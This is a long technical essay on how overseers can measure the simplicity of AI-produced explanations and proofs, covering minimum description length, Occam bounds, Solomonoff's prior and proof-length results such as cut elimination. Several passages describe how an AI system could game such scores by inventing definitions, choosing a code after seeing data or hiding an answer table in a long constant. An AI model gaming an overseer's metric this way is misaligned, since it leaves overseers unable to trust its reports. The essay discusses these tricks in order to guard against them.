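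Definitions can shorten proofs in the way that decimal notation shortens numbers. A million strokes become seven digits because we have names for ten, a hundred and so on, and a few such names shorten every large number. Arbitrary strings can't always be shortened this much. If the number of names of each length grows only polynomially with the length, some strings provably shrink by no more than a constant factor. A definition is therefore evidence of a real pattern if it shortens many different proofs, but not if it shortens only one, since one can always name the whole proof.

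*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes that AI agents exploring mathematics should look for areas where definitions compress a lot, because results there are more likely to be fruitful and explainable. This is a sensible way to guide exploration, but if the same agents also write the definitions that determine the compression score, someone else should check that those definitions are useful beyond the result at hand.

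### Charging for definitions

The most direct remedy is to count every definition and lemma that isn't in an agreed library. The one-line proof above then has 3,001 lines. Each addition should count once, however often the proof uses it. Suppose a lemma takes 2,000 bits to prove and 20 bits to cite, and a proof uses it five times. Counting the lemma's proof once and adding the five citations gives 2,100 bits, compared with 10,000 for writing the argument out each time, so a proof that finds a reusable lemma counts as simpler.

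For a lemma with only one use, the same rule gives 2,020 bits instead of 2,000. The rule slightly penalises an author who splits a long argument into named parts, even if the parts make the argument easier to read. A stricter rule that rejected rarely used definitions would also reject some human work. According to *Lean Census* (2026), 57% of the definitions in mathlib have fewer than three theorems. Some of these definitions may prove useful later, which a score for a single proof can't account for.

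The overseer also has to decide which version of the library to use. Mathlib keeps growing, and a 3,001-line proof shrinks to one line once its helper lemma is added. Counting it as one line may be fair if reviewers accepted the lemma because others need it. But the overseer should use the same dated version of the library for all candidates, preferably one from before the AI system started work.

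### A two-part code declared in advance

Minimum description length (MDL) adds the cost of a hypothesis to the cost of whatever it fails to predict. With H for the hypothesis and D for the data, the rule is to choose the H that minimises

```
L(H) + L(D|H)
```

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write the data for someone who already has H.

In the earlier loan example, a one-line rule disagrees with the network on 8% of applications, and a rule with six conditions disagrees on 1%. Suppose the declared code needs 40 bits for the first rule and 240 for the second. Someone who has the applications and a rule can reconstruct the network's decisions from a list of corrections, which states how many exceptions there are and then identifies them. For the one-line rule and 100 applications, identifying the 8 exceptions takes about 37 bits, and stating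 their number takes about 7 more.

| | One-line rule | Six-condition rule |
|---|---|---|
| L(H) | 40 | 240 |
| L(D\|H), 100 applications | 44 | 13 |
| **Total** | **84** | **253** |
| L(D\|H), 1,000 applications | 408 | 88 |
| **Total** | **448** | **328** |

With 100 applications, the one-line rule counts as simpler, and with 1,000 the longer rule does. The description language can still change the result. If another code needed 400 bits for the six conditions, the longer rule's total for 1,000 applications would be 488 bits, and the one-line rule would again be simpler. But with 10,000 applications and the same error rates, the longer rule saves about 3,200 bits of corrections, far more than any plausible difference between codes in the length of the six conditions. An overseer can usually run a network on more inputs, which makes the comparison depend somewhat less on the code.

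This doesn't help when the candidates fit equally well. Neither "it carries out addition" nor "it has stored a table of 100 sums" needs corrections, so only L(H) can separate them. Valid formal proofs also have no data to correct, so their whole score comes from L(H), the part that depends most on the language.

According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, there are no clear guidelines for choosing a code for hypotheses. The data do have a principled code, which takes −log₂ P(D|H) bits once a hypothesis assigns them probabilities. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives an example from neural networks, where someone has to decide how precisely to write each parameter, and that decision changes the balance between the length of the hypothesis and the length of the data given the hypothesis. A prequential code avoids this choice by predicting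 each data point from the earlier ones and adding up the code lengths, but it doesn't give a length for the explanation the overseer wants to judge.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, encode each parameter as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits to describe than 0.02234 (1117/50,000). In ordinary binary notation, however, 1/10 has no exact finite form. Their encoding reflects what people who use fractions find simple, which is reasonable, but another team could have chosen a different one.

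In one experiment, a search program evolved small networks to predict strings such as "aaabbb", with equal numbers of a's and b's. Under MDL, it selected a network that took 139 bits to describe and 1,529 bits to encode the training data, 1,668 in total. Under a common alternative that penalises the size of the parameters, it selected a network that took 460 bits to describe and 1,498 to encode the data, 1,958 in total. The larger network saved 31 bits on the training data but took 321 more to describe, and it gave zero probability to some correct continuations in the test strings. Researchers have also applied MDL to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can label.

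Declaring the code in advance prevents the trick with U_bad, because nobody can reserve a short code for a candidate that doesn't exist yet. But an AI system can still learn what the code undercounts. If a code counts constants but not their digits, a single constant with thousands of digits can hold the entire table of answers. Abudy and colleagues warn that one network parameter could store a whole body of text this way, and their code does count the digits.

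A published code may also penalise clumsy wording. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) avoids this by defining the description length of a function as the length of the shortest hypothesis that computes it. This definition is better for comparing ideas, but the overseer then has to search for the shortest version of each candidate and will usually have only an upper bound on its length.

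### Length relative to the reader

A definition adds nothing to the length of an explanation for a reader who already knows it. This suggests measuring K(x|reader), the conditional form of K that takes everything the reader knows as input. By this measure, the sine waves in explanation A have a short description for an engineer and a long one for someone who has never studied trigonometry. "Non-prime" adds forty conditions to the description for a reader who hasn't learned them yet.

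Tromp's language has an exact definition of simplicity relative to what a reader already knows, in which the program receives the known objects as extra inputs. The reader's knowledge is difficult to write down. For a Lean expert, mathlib and a few textbooks might be a fair approximation. For a regulator who must approve a loan model, one could use a glossary and test whether the regulator can apply each term in it. What a reader knows is at least something an overseer can investigate, unlike which universal machine is natural.

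*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that adding prior knowledge also largely solves the problem of short strings. If we put all relevant scientific knowledge in front of x, the combined string is long, and predictions about how it continues will mostly not depend on the machine. This is plausible for machines not tailored to the question. But the guarantee for K(x|reader) does not improve, because the invariance theorem has the same kind of constant for the conditional form. For example, U_bad can still print s from a single bit without using the prior knowledge.

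Like K, K(x|reader) does not depend on computation time. If a reader knows the axioms and the statement of a theorem, K(x|reader) is close to zero for the first proof that a blind search would find, even though the reader does not know that proof.

### The code length of a language model

An overseer can use a language model to roughly calculate a text's length relative to a reader who has read an enormous amount. The model assigns a probability p to each next word, or part of a word, and the code length of the text is the sum of −log₂ p over all of them. A word with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,000 adds about ten. Familiar terms add few bits, while a term the AI system has just invented adds many the first time it appears. The calculation takes seconds, and two overseers using the same model get the same number.

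The code length a language model gives a text measures how well the text fits what the model learned from its training text. Sterkenburg explains why this can't be a neutral measure of simplicity. Every probability distribution corresponds to a way of assigning description lengths, and vice versa, so any predictor assigns higher probability to texts that are "simple" in its own sense. A routine induction in standard phrasing will probably get a shorter code than a proof with one new idea, even if the new idea makes the argument much easier to follow. A common misconception can also get a shorter code than a true but unusual claim.

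Under a language model, "all emeralds are green" has a much shorter code than "all emeralds are grue" because people have written the first kind of sentence far more often. This measure is close to Goodman's entrenchment, which counts how often people have projected a word successfully, though a language model also learns from unsuccessful predictions and from fiction. Code length under a language model may be the best available answer to the grue problem for everyday concepts. It is weakest when an AI system has found a concept that nobody has written about, and the overseer then has to read the definition.

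The choice of model also matters because a model tends to give high probability to text like its own output, so it will probably score its own explanation as shorter than a competitor's. The overseer should score all the candidates with a model that wrote none of them, then repeat the comparison with a second model to see whether the ranking changes.

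## Whether a simpler explanation is more likely to be correct

When two explanations fit the same data, an overseer may assume the shorter one is more likely to be right. The best formal support for this assumption is the Occam bound, a theorem about prediction from *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). The title refers to the advice to prefer simple theories, which is named after the medieval philosopher William of Occam.

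The theorem concerns hypotheses that answer yes or no for every possible input, such as a rule that predicts whether a network will approve a loan. Suppose that a hypothesis takes l bits in a code that someone fixed before seeing the data, and that it gives the right answer on all of m independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − d,

```
error ≤ (l ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m
```

The error is the share of new cases from the same source that the hypothesis gets wrong, and d is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample. The argument follows Kearns and Vazirani's textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* (1994):

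1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds e. It gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − e, so it gets all m right with a probability below (1 − e)^m.
2. There are at most 2^l hypotheses of l bits. The chance that any bad one among them gets all m examples right is therefore at most 2^l (1 − e)^m.
3. Since (1 − e)^m is at most exp(−em), this chance is no more than d when e has the value in the formula.

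With 10,000 examples and d = 0.01, the limits are as follows:

| Length of the hypothesis | Limit on its error |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.7% |
| 1,000 bits | 7% |
| 10,000 bits | 69% |

A table that stores the 10,000 answers takes about 10,000 bits. For a hypothesis that long, the theorem gives no useful guarantee, because its bound on the error is no better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

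The bound uses the length of the hypothesis as written, so an overseer can apply it with only an upper bound on the hypothesis's complexity, without finding the shortest version. The formula also covers candidates of different lengths at once if no codeword is the beginning of another. In such a code the values of 2^(−l) add up to at most 1, so the overseer can give each hypothesis a share d·2^(−l) of the accepted risk.

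### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the future cases. It doesn't cover a recession if the rule was tested on loan applications from a boom year, and it doesn't apply at all if the AI system chose the examples. It also limits only the average error, so the mistakes could all fall on applicants from one neighbourhood.

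The hypothesis must also fit every example. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* points out that the original results assume samples without noise. A related bound allows for mistakes by adding a margin to the error on the examples:

```
error ≤ error on the examples + √((l ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2m)
```

For the two loan rules from the MDL comparison, at 40 and 240 bits, the limits with d = 0.01 are:

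| | 1,000 applications | 10,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| One-line rule | 8% + 12.7% = 20.7% | 8% + 4.0% = 12.0% |
| Six-condition rule | 1% + 29.2% = 30.2% | 1% + 9.2% = 10.2% |

As with MDL, the longer rule comes out ahead once there are enough data.

The guarantee does not hold if an AI system picks the code after seeing the data. For example, the system could store all 10,000 answers in a table, with "no" for every other application, and then define a code in which this table is the single bit 1. The formula would give an error below 0.06%, although the table may be wrong about half of all new applications. The second step of the proof fails because it counts only two one-bit hypotheses. The system would have built a different table for different answers, so the count has to include all 2^10,000 tables it could have built.

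The overseer can let the system have some choice of code if the overseer counts the bits needed to name the chosen code. If the system may choose among 1,000 codes that the overseer listed in advance, naming one takes about 10 more bits and raises the limit by 0.07 percentage points.

Testing on new data is a better remedy, because a hypothesis's length doesn't matter when the test examples played no part in choosing it. If the hypothesis gets 1,000 new examples right, its error is at most 0.46% at the same level of confidence, whether it is 100 bits long or a million. Testing six candidates on the same new examples raises the limit only to 0.64%. An overseer who can run a network on new inputs therefore has little need to use length as evidence that an explanation predicts well.

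Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, stresses that such guarantees hold before anyone draws the sample. The 99% means that the procedure rarely goes wrong, not that this particular hypothesis has a 99% chance of being accurate. To calculate that chance, the overseer also needs to specify how probable each hypothesis was before the sample was drawn.

### Solomonoff's prior

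Solomonoff proposed a way to assign those starting probabilities, which statisticians call a prior. His method uses random coin tosses as the program for a universal machine. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of l bits is 2^(−l), so each extra bit halves the probability. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one is 20 bits shorter, the shorter one is about a million times more probable under this prior.

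Length here means the length of a program, and by that measure some explanations that sound simple are not. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* repeats a joke by the novelist Robert Heinlein that the simplest explanation is always "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short, but a program that used it to predict anything would have to specify what witches can do.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the total error of predictions from this prior if some computable process generates the data. Over an endless sequence of yes-or-no predictions, the expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the number of bits in the shortest description of that process. However, nobody can compute these predictions exactly.

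The prior helps much less in comparing two finished explanations, because it depends on the chosen language. In the tide example, explanation A was 150 bits shorter in one language and explanation B was 110 bits shorter in the other. The first language therefore makes A about 10^45 times more probable than B, and the second makes B about 10^33 times more probable than A. Either figure an overseer reported would mostly reflect the choice of language.

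Every prior has to favour simplicity in the end. Probabilities add up to 1, so only finitely many hypotheses can each have a probability above one in a million, and all sufficiently long ones must fall below that. But this doesn't determine whether a hypothesis of 300 bits should be more probable than one of 450. The shorter one would be more probable if the world had been produced by a machine fed with coin tosses, but we would need some reason to think it arose that way.

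### The case against simplicity as a mark of truth

Sterkenburg reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguishes two versions of Occam's razor. According to the first, simple hypotheses are preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. According to the second, if two hypotheses have the same error on the data, the simpler one will probably make fewer errors on new cases. Domingos rejects the second version, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems.

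A small example illustrates these theorems. Suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers to ten inputs, and an overseer has seen seven of the answers. A simple rule and a complicated rule both fit those seven. The other three answers have eight possible combinations, and across all eight, each rule gets an average of 1.5 answers right. Simplicity gives no advantage unless some combinations are more likely than others. More recent versions of the theorems avoid the averaging and show that every learning method fails in some situations where another method succeeds.

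Treating all eight combinations as equally likely is a strong assumption, since it means that nobody could learn anything about the rest from the seven known answers. The theorems therefore show only that the success of simple rules depends on facts about the subject, not that simple rules do badly in practice.

This is compatible with the Occam bound, which doesn't guarantee that a short hypothesis will fit. If the network's answers were coin tosses, the chance that some 100-bit hypothesis matched all 10,000 would be at most 2^(−9,900). So when one does match, the overseer has good reason to think the hypothesis captures a real pattern.

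But the bound is tighter whenever there are fewer hypotheses to choose from, and short codes are only one way to limit their number. Suppose a rule checks up to 50 yes-or-no fields on a loan form. It can require each field to be "yes", require it to be "no" or ignore it, which gives 3^50 possible rules. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.6% for every rule, whether it mentions two fields or all 50. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, writing that in such results "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later derived a similar guarantee for an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of complicated hypotheses.

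The limits are also only upper bounds on the error rate, so a hypothesis with a limit of 7% may be perfect, while one with a limit of 0.7% may be wrong on 0.5% of cases. The overseer can infer that the two disagree on at most 7.7% of cases. Running the network on some of the cases where they disagree will show which hypothesis predicts it better.

Two recent papers on decision theory reject the link between simplicity and truth. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they know of no "serious foundation" for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, however one defines simplicity. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, repeats the claim and contrasts it with the philosopher Richard Swinburne's view that it is a basic principle that simplicity is evidence for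 truth. Calling the principle basic doesn't give people who don't already accept it any further reason to do so.

Part of Dominitz and Manski's case is that simple and complex things coexist in nature, as particles and galaxies do. This is weak evidence, since a simple rule can have complicated consequences. Their stronger objection is to the habit of choosing a single hypothesis when several fit. They study missing data, where this habit does real damage. For example, the main US household survey on employment had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025. Suppose that 60% of those who responded had jobs. The simplest assumption is that people who didn't respond were employed at the same rate, which makes the overall figure 60%. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 40% to 73%, and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range.

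Manski's alternative is to keep every hypothesis that fits and choose an action that is reasonable under all of them. An overseer can often do this. For example, if both explanations of a loan model imply that the bank should withdraw it, the overseer doesn't need to decide which is true. This approach works less well when the overseer has to publish or build on a single explanation.

### Sterkenburg's means-ends argument

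Sterkenburg accepts that no theorem shows that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. He justifies Occam's razor as a means to an end, arguing that we need to start from a simple class of hypotheses if we want a guarantee that learning from data will work. Simplicity here is a property of the class, and he denies that learning theory provides any robust measure of simplicity for a single hypothesis.

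He measures the simplicity of a class by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class can match every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side can do this for three points but never for four, so their VC dimension is 3. The measure doesn't depend on how anyone writes the hypotheses down, and it can differ sharply from their length. For example, the class of sine curves with one adjustable number has an infinite VC dimension.

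A central theorem in the field says that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that with enough examples, some method will probably find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in the class, whatever process generates the data. The number of examples needed grows with

```
(VC dimension + ln(1/d)) / e²
```

where e is how far the result may fall short of the best in the class. A simpler class therefore comes with a stronger guarantee. But the guarantee is "model-relative", in Sterkenburg's term, because the best hypothesis in a badly chosen class may still be poor. He therefore recommends expressing what we already know as a class that is as simple as possible, to the extent we can. A class with a single hypothesis would be the simplest of all, but then there would be nothing left to learn.

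Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, a sequel with the same main title, considers what to do when our knowledge is too vague to choose a small class of hypotheses. He starts from a series of increasingly complex classes and adds a penalty for complexity to the error on the data. He argues that this is a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe the truth is simple. In his example with 100 nested classes, the margin of error in the guarantee falls by about half if the best hypothesis is in the 25th class, and grows by about 2% if it is only in the last class.

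This answers the charge that a preference for simplicity must assume a simple world. It doesn't determine how to arrange the classes, which Sterkenburg leaves to our knowledge of the subject. He also notes that modern neural networks often learn well from extremely complex classes without any such penalty, which the classical theory doesn't explain.

The argument supports an overseer restricting the format of answers before the AI system starts, for instance to rules with at most six conditions on a fixed list of fields. It gives much less support to collecting answers in any format and then picking the shortest.

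### When the simplest fit is the wrong one

Simplicity is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, and new data can't always make up for that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied explanations of behaviour that combine what a person wants with how the person turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes.

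Suppose a man buys a gym membership every January and never goes. At least three explanations fit:

- He wants to get fit and overestimates his willpower.
- He wants to pay for a gym and stay at home, and he achieves this perfectly.
- He wants the exact opposite of what he does, and he gets every decision wrong.

All three can predict everything he does, so watching him for another ten years won't separate them.

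A simpler explanation is not always more likely to be correct. When we explain a person's behaviour by what he wants, for example, some absurd explanations are among the shortest. Any explanation that predicts his behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. Given a program that does so, it takes only a few more bits to say that he wants whatever the program outputs and always gets what he wants. Changing a sign gives another explanation, in which he wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Both are within a constant of the minimum length. An explanation that describes his goals and weaknesses separately will usually take more bits, although it is the one most of us would believe.

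An AI system that acts on the first explanation might help him find a gym partner, while one that acts on the second should sell him another membership. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions beyond behaviour and simplicity, for example that people's sincere statements about their goals are usually some guide to them. One could build such assumptions into the description language so that the sensible explanation becomes the shortest, but then the reason for choosing it would be the assumptions rather than simplicity.

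### Length and error in proofs

Once a proof has passed a reliable checker, its length has no bearing on whether it is correct. In an unchecked proof, each step is another chance to go wrong. If every step has a 0.1% chance of containing an error and the errors are independent, all n steps are sound with a probability of 0.999^n:

| Steps | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 500 | 61% |
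| 2,000 | 14% |

These figures are a good reason to distrust very long unchecked proofs, but the assumption that errors are independent often fails. An AI system that misunderstands a definition will repeat the mistake wherever it uses the definition. Suppose that nine proofs in ten have no errors, and one in ten has a misunderstanding that causes errors in 1% of its steps. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but about 90% of 500-step proofs are now entirely sound because the errors are concentrated in fewer proofs.

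The error rate also depends on the size of the steps. A proof may be short because it uses "clearly" where a careful author would write five lines. If a proof has 100 large steps with a 1% chance of error in each, it has only a 37% chance of being sound. Spelling it out in 500 small steps with a 0.1% chance of error in each raises this to 61%, so here the longer version is more likely to be correct. If proofs aren't checked, an overseer who asks for the shortest one may get the one with the most gaps.

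Errors also don't occur at random. If a theorem is false, every purported proof of it contains an error, however low the usual error rate is. If the theorem is true but hard to prove, an error is most likely to be in the hardest step. A system that keeps trying until a reviewer accepts its proof will also tend to end up with errors that reviewers miss. So it makes sense to spend reading time on the steps that contain the main idea, even if hundreds of routine steps go unread.

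## What proof theory says about short proofs

David Hilbert wanted a criterion for choosing between correct proofs. In 1900 he presented an influential list of open problems, 23 in the published version. In 2000 the historian Rüdiger Thiele found a 24th in one of Hilbert's notebooks. Thiele's *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem* translates the note, in which Hilbert says he had planned to ask for criteria of simplicity, or for a proof that certain proofs are the simplest possible. Hilbert wrote that "under a given set of conditions there can be but one simplest proof."

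Hilbert thought that counting could sometimes settle which proof is simpler. In elementary geometry, for example, he matched the steps of a proof to operations such as addition, so that one could compare proofs of Pythagoras's theorem by counting the operations in each. Émile Lemoine had done something similar for ruler-and-compass constructions in 1888. He broke each construction into five kinds of basic operation, such as placing the compass on a given point, and scored it by the number of operations it took.

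Nobody knows why Hilbert dropped the problem. Thiele guesses that he dropped it because the theory of proofs barely existed in 1900. Hilbert mentioned the question again in a lecture in 1917, but according to *What is Hilbert's 24th Problem?* (Kahle and Oitavem, 2018), his school never took it up.

Later work hasn't produced an accepted criterion either, mainly because people mean several things by a simple proof. Thiele lists its length, its techniques, how familiar its concepts are, how general it is and how new its ideas are, and these can easily conflict. Kahle and Oitavem point to a collection of more than 350 proofs of Pythagoras's theorem and doubt that anyone would want to call the shortest one the simplest. They often find it easy to say which of two proofs is simpler, but see no general rule in the examples. People who build automatic provers mostly count inference steps. *Proof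 Simplification and Automated Theorem Proving* (2018) suggests also considering the number of paths from the axioms and the size of the formulas, but leaves open what a reasonable measure would be.

Length is at least something logicians can define exactly, and they have proved a good deal about it.

### A theorem's length says little about its proof's length

An overseer who receives 17 million lines of proof for a one-line theorem may wonder whether so many were necessary. The length of the theorem can't answer this. There is no computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. This holds for any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. The argument is short:

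1. Suppose that there is such an f, and take any statement S of n symbols.
2. Compute f(n) and list every string of symbols up to that length.
3. Check whether any string on the list is a proof of S. If none is, S has no proof at all, since f guarantees that any theorem of n symbols has a proof on the list.

This procedure would tell us, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Alonzo Church's and Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no program can do that. Pudlak (1998) notes in *The Lengths of Proofs* that the same holds for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", even without any arithmetic. It doesn't hold for propositional logic, which lacks "for all" and "there exists", because each formula has finitely many combinations of true and false to try, which gives a computable limit.

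So for any computable limit on proof length, such as 2^(2^n), some theorem has no proof that short. But the argument doesn't identify the theorem. The four-colour theorem, for example, has only long proofs so far, and Pudlak considers it a very distant goal to show that a theorem like this has no short proof in a standard theory. Logicians can show this only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems.

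If an overseer already has a valid proof of N symbols, a program can find the shortest proof in that system by checking every shorter string. The same kind of search can't compute Kolmogorov complexity, because a candidate program may run forever, whereas checking a candidate proof always ends. In practice, there are too many strings for this search to work on anything but tiny proofs.

### Stronger axioms can make proofs much shorter

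In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that the length of a theorem's shortest proof depends heavily on the axioms. He considered a series of systems that starts with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The next system adds sets of numbers, the one after that adds sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of each system has a proof of length m in the next system but no proof of length f(m) or less in the original one.

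Gödel never published a proof of his theorem on lengths of proofs. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) credits other logicians, including Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski in 1971, with proofs for length measured in symbols. Gödel measured length in steps, which is harder because a single step can contain a formula of any size. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for steps.

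If we measure a proof's length in symbols, the speed-up follows from the previous result by an idea of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski. Let T be a theory like the one above, and let A be a statement that T can't prove.

1. Add A to T as an axiom. For any statement S, the combined statement "A or S" now has a proof barely longer than itself, because A alone is enough to prove it.
2. Suppose that a computable function limited how much longer T's own proofs can be. We could then calculate a limit for "A or S", search all proofs in T up to that limit, and find out whether T proves "A or S".
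3. T proves "A or S" exactly when T with the extra axiom "not A" proves S. So the search would also tell us whether T with "not A" proves S.
4. T with "not A" is consistent, because T can't prove A, and it includes basic arithmetic. No program can decide what such a theory proves, so there is no such function.

Gödel's series fits this pattern, since each system proves that the previous one is consistent, which the previous one can't do itself.

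Statements of the form "A or S" are artificial, but Harvey Friedman found more natural examples. One concerns finite trees, which are branching diagrams. If the trees in a sequence grow slowly enough and the sequence is long enough, some tree fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic proves a particular case of this, but the length of its shortest proof is at least 2^(2^(2^…)), a tower of 1,000 twos. The same statement has a short proof in a system that also allows sets of numbers.

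The choice of axioms can affect the length of proofs even when it doesn't change which statements can be proved. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, two natural sets of axioms prove exactly the same statements, but some proofs are at least doubly exponentially longer with one set than with the other.

An overseer should therefore compare the lengths of two proofs only if both use the same axioms, because a proof that assumes an extra axiom may be shorter for that reason alone. Two clean Lean proofs will normally meet this condition, since they can use at most the same three axioms.

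### Finding a short proof is hard

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of n symbols. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from setting up the axioms. He considered such slow growth quite possible.

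Buss notes that Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so a method whose running time grew like some fixed power of n would give similarly fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. Without assuming P ≠ NP, Buss can prove only that the time must grow at least roughly in proportion to n.

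Estimating the length of the shortest proof is hard even in propositional logic. Michael Alekhnovich, Sam Buss, Shlomo Moran and Toniann Pitassi showed in 2001 that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always estimate this length to within any constant factor, even 1,000. Their result covers all the usual propositional proof systems.

A small example gives the idea. Suppose that T1, T2, T3 and T4 are four unrelated true formulas, each of which takes 10,000 symbols to prove, and that the theorem is

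```
(T1 or T2) and (T2 or T3) and (T3 or T4)
```

Proving the first formula in each bracket means proving T1, T2 and T3, which takes about 30,000 symbols. Proving only T2 and T3 covers all three brackets and takes about 20,000. With thousands of formulas and long brackets, the theorem is still easy to prove, but finding the smallest set of formulas that covers every bracket is NP-hard, and so is getting within a constant factor of the smallest.

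Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved a stronger result in 2019 for resolution, a proof system behind many automatic solvers. Its single rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". They showed that if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can always find a resolution proof whose length is within a fixed power of the minimum. So even an overseer who would accept a proof as long as the square or cube of the minimum couldn't count on finding one quickly.

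The choice of proof system matters here too. Pudlak mentions simple propositional truths whose resolution proofs are all exponentially long. The best-known example is that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Textbook systems for propositional logic have proofs of this fact whose length grows only as a power of n.

All these hardness results concern the worst case, so an AI system may still be very good at shortening the proofs that come up in practice. But a proof it fails to shorten any further could still be much longer than the shortest one.

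### Cuts, and what it costs to remove them

Proofs of the same theorem can differ so much in length partly because some of them use lemmas. Logicians write the use of a lemma as a rule called cut:

```
Γ ⊢ A        Δ, A ⊢ C
-----------------------
       Γ, Δ ⊢ C
```

If the assumptions Γ prove A, and the assumptions Δ together with A prove C, then Γ and Δ together prove C. This step is called a cut, and it removes the intermediate claim A from the final result. In Lean, the tactic `have` makes a cut.

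In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in first-order logic that uses cuts can be converted into one without them. His method replaces each cut according to the form of its lemma. If the lemma is "B and D", its proof must at some point have established B and D separately, and the main argument must take them apart again. The cut can therefore be replaced with two cuts on the shorter claims B and D. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, sets out the full argument, in which every replacement either shortens the claim or moves the cut closer to the start of the proof. The process must eventually end, and no cuts remain when it does.

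Every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the theorem, except that it may mention different particular objects. An author therefore needs a cut to bring in a concept from elsewhere. A related idea in the philosophy of mathematics is purity, which means proving a theorem with only the concepts that belong to it. Kahle and Oitavem report that there generally seems to be a trade-off between purity and simplicity.

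Removing cuts can make a proof much longer, because it may copy a lemma's proof to every place that uses the lemma. Suppose a proof has a chain of 30 lemmas, where each is used twice to prove the next and the last is used twice to prove the theorem. Removing the cuts then produces 2^30, or about a billion, copies of the first lemma's proof.

This growth is still only one exponential. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed independently, in papers from 1979, that eliminating cuts can lengthen proofs by more than any fixed number of exponentials stacked on top of each other. In Orevkov's paper, *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, we can read P(v, u, w) as "v + 2^u = w". The premises of each formula are then that one can always add 1, and that adding 2^u twice amounts to adding 2^(u+1). The conclusion is that a certain number exists. In successive formulas, this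 number is 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and then 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

With cuts, each further number takes only a little extra work. The first useful lemma is that if one can add 2^u to every number, one can also add 2^(u+1) to every number. Later lemmas state increasingly complicated properties of the same kind. A cut-free proof can't state these general properties because they aren't part of the theorem. It has to build the number from separate additions of 1, so its length is at least roughly the size of the number.

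The complexity of the lemmas determines how much a proof can grow when they are removed. Buss (2012) shows in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* that, in the worst case, the number of stacked exponentials is within a constant of the maximum depth of the formulas in the original proof, where depth is how many logical operations are nested inside one another.

The philosopher George Boolos made the same point with a single inference in his 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut*. According to Aryal, the inference has an ordinary derivation of a few pages, which proves a handful of lemmas and then uses them, but any cut-free derivation is too long to write down in the physical universe. Boolos concluded that we can do without lemmas only in principle.

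This also makes it harder to say what a proof's length is a property of. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) argues that Hilbert's note also asked when two proofs are essentially the same, although Kahle and Oitavem say he didn't address that question as such. One answer, which *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) traces to the logician Dag Prawitz, is that two proofs are the same if they have the same normal form, roughly the form left after removing all detours through lemmas. By that standard, a readable proof and one too long for the universe to hold can be the same. Length then measures how someone has organised the proof, which is often what an overseer cares about.

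### What a length count rewards

Aryal gives a small Lean proof with one cut, adapted here with new names:

```
theorem demo_cut (x y z : Nat) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hyz : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have hxz : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans hxy hyz
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le hxz
```

The second line proves the intermediate claim that x is at most z, and the third line uses it once. Without the cut, a single line is enough:

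```
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le (Nat.le_trans hxy hyz)
```

Suppose we count every name as one symbol, so that `Nat.le_trans hxy hyz` has three. Making the cut costs one symbol, and so does each use of hxz. If a longer theorem needed the same claim several times, the totals would be:

| Uses of the claim | Written out each time | Proved once and cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 |
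| 10 | 30 | 14 |

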